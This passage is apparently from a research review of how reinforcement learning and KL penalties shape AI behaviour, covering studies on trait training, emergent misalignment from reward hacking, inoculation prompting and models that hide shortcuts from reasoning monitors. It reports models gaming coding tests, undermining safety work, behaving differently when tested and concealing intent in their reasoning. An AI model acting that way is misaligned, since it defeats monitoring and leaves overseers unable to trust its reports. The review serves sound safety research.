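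More frequent refusals and better test recognition can explain only part of the improvement. The trained model refused in 23.9% of alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But when the researchers compared only prompts that neither model refused, the trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have become better at recognising tests. It still did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations drawn from real use, which are harder to recognise as tests, though the average gain was only 3.6 points. That smaller gain is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

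The trained model's good behaviour was also harder to undo. When the models were prompted to play a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The trained model also kept more of its good behaviour after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but that test compared it with a model that had had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

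OpenAI presents the fifteen traits as a starting point for research, not as an answer to which values AI should have. The study does not mention a KL penalty, so it does not compare different settings of β.

In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. With GPT-OSS-20B, they reproduced the main results: better behaviour in fields left out of training, higher scores on alignment benchmarks and more resistance to harmful role-play prompts. The effects were much weaker in two other models. They suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. They trained with GRPO for 100 steps and mainly compared models rather than KL weights.

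The replication makes it less likely that the effect depends on something peculiar to OpenAI's systems. It also shows that the same recipe can't be relied on to work with every model.

### From gaming tests to wider misbehaviour

Bad behaviour learned in training can also carry over to unrelated situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on documents describing ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to use them, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on unrelated evaluations, in some cases by trying to undermine safety work.

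Three remedies helped. The most direct was to prevent the reward hacking. The second was to make the safety training more varied, because RLHF on ordinary chat prompts had improved the model's behaviour in chat but left problems in agent tasks. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model kept doing it but misbehaved much less in other situations.

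Inoculation prompting is the most informative of these because only the instructions changed, while the tricks and the reward for them stayed the same. A plausible explanation, in line with the persona selection model, is that breaking the rules suggests a dishonest character, while doing something the prompt allows does not. If so, the context of a rewarded act affects what the model learns from it.

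Anthropic has not published the full details of this training, so outsiders can't tell whether a KL penalty increased or reduced the spread of misbehaviour.

### Varying the strength of the penalty

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models, and did vary β. Golechha, Black and Bloom reported the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on hard programming problems with three known loopholes. Some models received prompts that described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. Others learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning.

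Most models whose prompts described the loopholes learned to exploit them. Of the models trained only on documents about the loopholes, both Olmo models learned to exploit them and neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than in Anthropic's study. The Olmo models trained on documents misbehaved at average rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across the misalignment tests, mostly because of a single test on which one model misbehaved 65% of the time. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, and models trained with it had the highest rates on two of the tests.

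Golechha and colleagues used KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 for the models with hints in their prompts, and 0.1 as well for the larger Olmo. Reward hacking appeared at most of these values and developed faster when the penalty was weaker. With one style of hint, the larger Olmo's average misalignment rate was 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% at β = 0.1.

That is only weak evidence that the penalty helps. The smaller Olmo misbehaved at almost the same rate without a penalty (4.0%) as with β = 0.02 (4.3%). Chance also produced differences of this size. In a version of the experiment that combined documents and hints, two runs of the smaller Olmo that differed only in random seed reached 10.1% and 14.8%.

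The penalty seemed to have a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning. At β = 0.02, a model would often reason as if it were solving the problem honestly, then submit an answer that used a loophole. Without a penalty, it more often discussed the loophole openly. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that uses the loophole without mentioning it may have memorised the trick, which might explain why this behaviour went with less misbehaviour elsewhere. They do not regard the effect as established, because they compared only a few runs. The title of a June 2026 follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, suggests the same effect (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer).

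Another possible explanation is that the penalised optimum preserves the odds between equally rewarded rollouts. Suppose that, among rollouts that exploit a loophole, the reference policy produces honest-sounding reasoning 50 times as often as an open plan to cheat. If both kinds pass the tests, the optimum keeps those odds at 50 to 1 for any positive β, while making both kinds more common. The penalty would therefore preserve the appearance of honest work even as the reward made cheating more common. Without a penalty, training can drift towards either kind of reasoning.

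This matters because developers often monitor models by reading their reasoning. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that it also complicates their misalignment results, since misbehaviour may be harder to detect in a model that does not reason openly about its aims. Misbehaviour could also go undetected if a model recognises that it is being tested. Telling one misaligned model that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically, though this effect was small and based on little data.

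### Penalising what a model writes about shortcuts

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a more direct case, in which training changed what a model disclosed about its actions. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

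The developers wanted the model to stop taking shortcuts, but part of what it learned was to stop writing about them. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on coding tasks, it kept cheating but hid its intent, and they advise developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning itself. Google likewise cites its accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

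The accident is not evidence about KL penalties, because the penalty involved was for taking shortcuts, not for departing from the reference policy, and Google does not normally disclose whether it uses a KL penalty. Either kind of penalty can affect a model's reasoning and actions differently, because its reasoning and its final answer are separate stretches of text.

Training for better behaviour does not always make a model's reasoning less informative. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a monitor spotted misbehaviour in their trained model at least as well as in the baseline on all three evaluations. Their reward favoured honesty and transparency, so it put less pressure on the model to conceal anything.

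### What follows while the penalty's effect is unknown

Of these studies, only the one by Golechha and colleagues compares different values of β, and it has too few runs to isolate the penalty's effect. We therefore can't tell whether a KL penalty helped good behaviour spread at OpenAI, or whether a weak one helped bad behaviour spread at Anthropic. These results don't show that dropping the penalty is safe or that keeping it protects users in new situations. The case for the penalty outside the training prompts rests on indirect evidence, such as the link between divergence and forgetting.

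A proper test would train the same starting model several times at each value of β. Judging from the smaller Olmo's results, misalignment rates may vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of roughly 3 percentage points. If so, researchers would need about nine runs per value for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two values. As in a test of reward-seeking, they would also have to compare models with the same training reward.

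The test should measure divergence from the reference model on both training prompts and unfamiliar ones, to show how far the penalty's effect extends beyond training. It should also judge models by their actions rather than their written reasoning, because a penalty that only made the reasoning sound more honest could otherwise be mistaken for an improvement.
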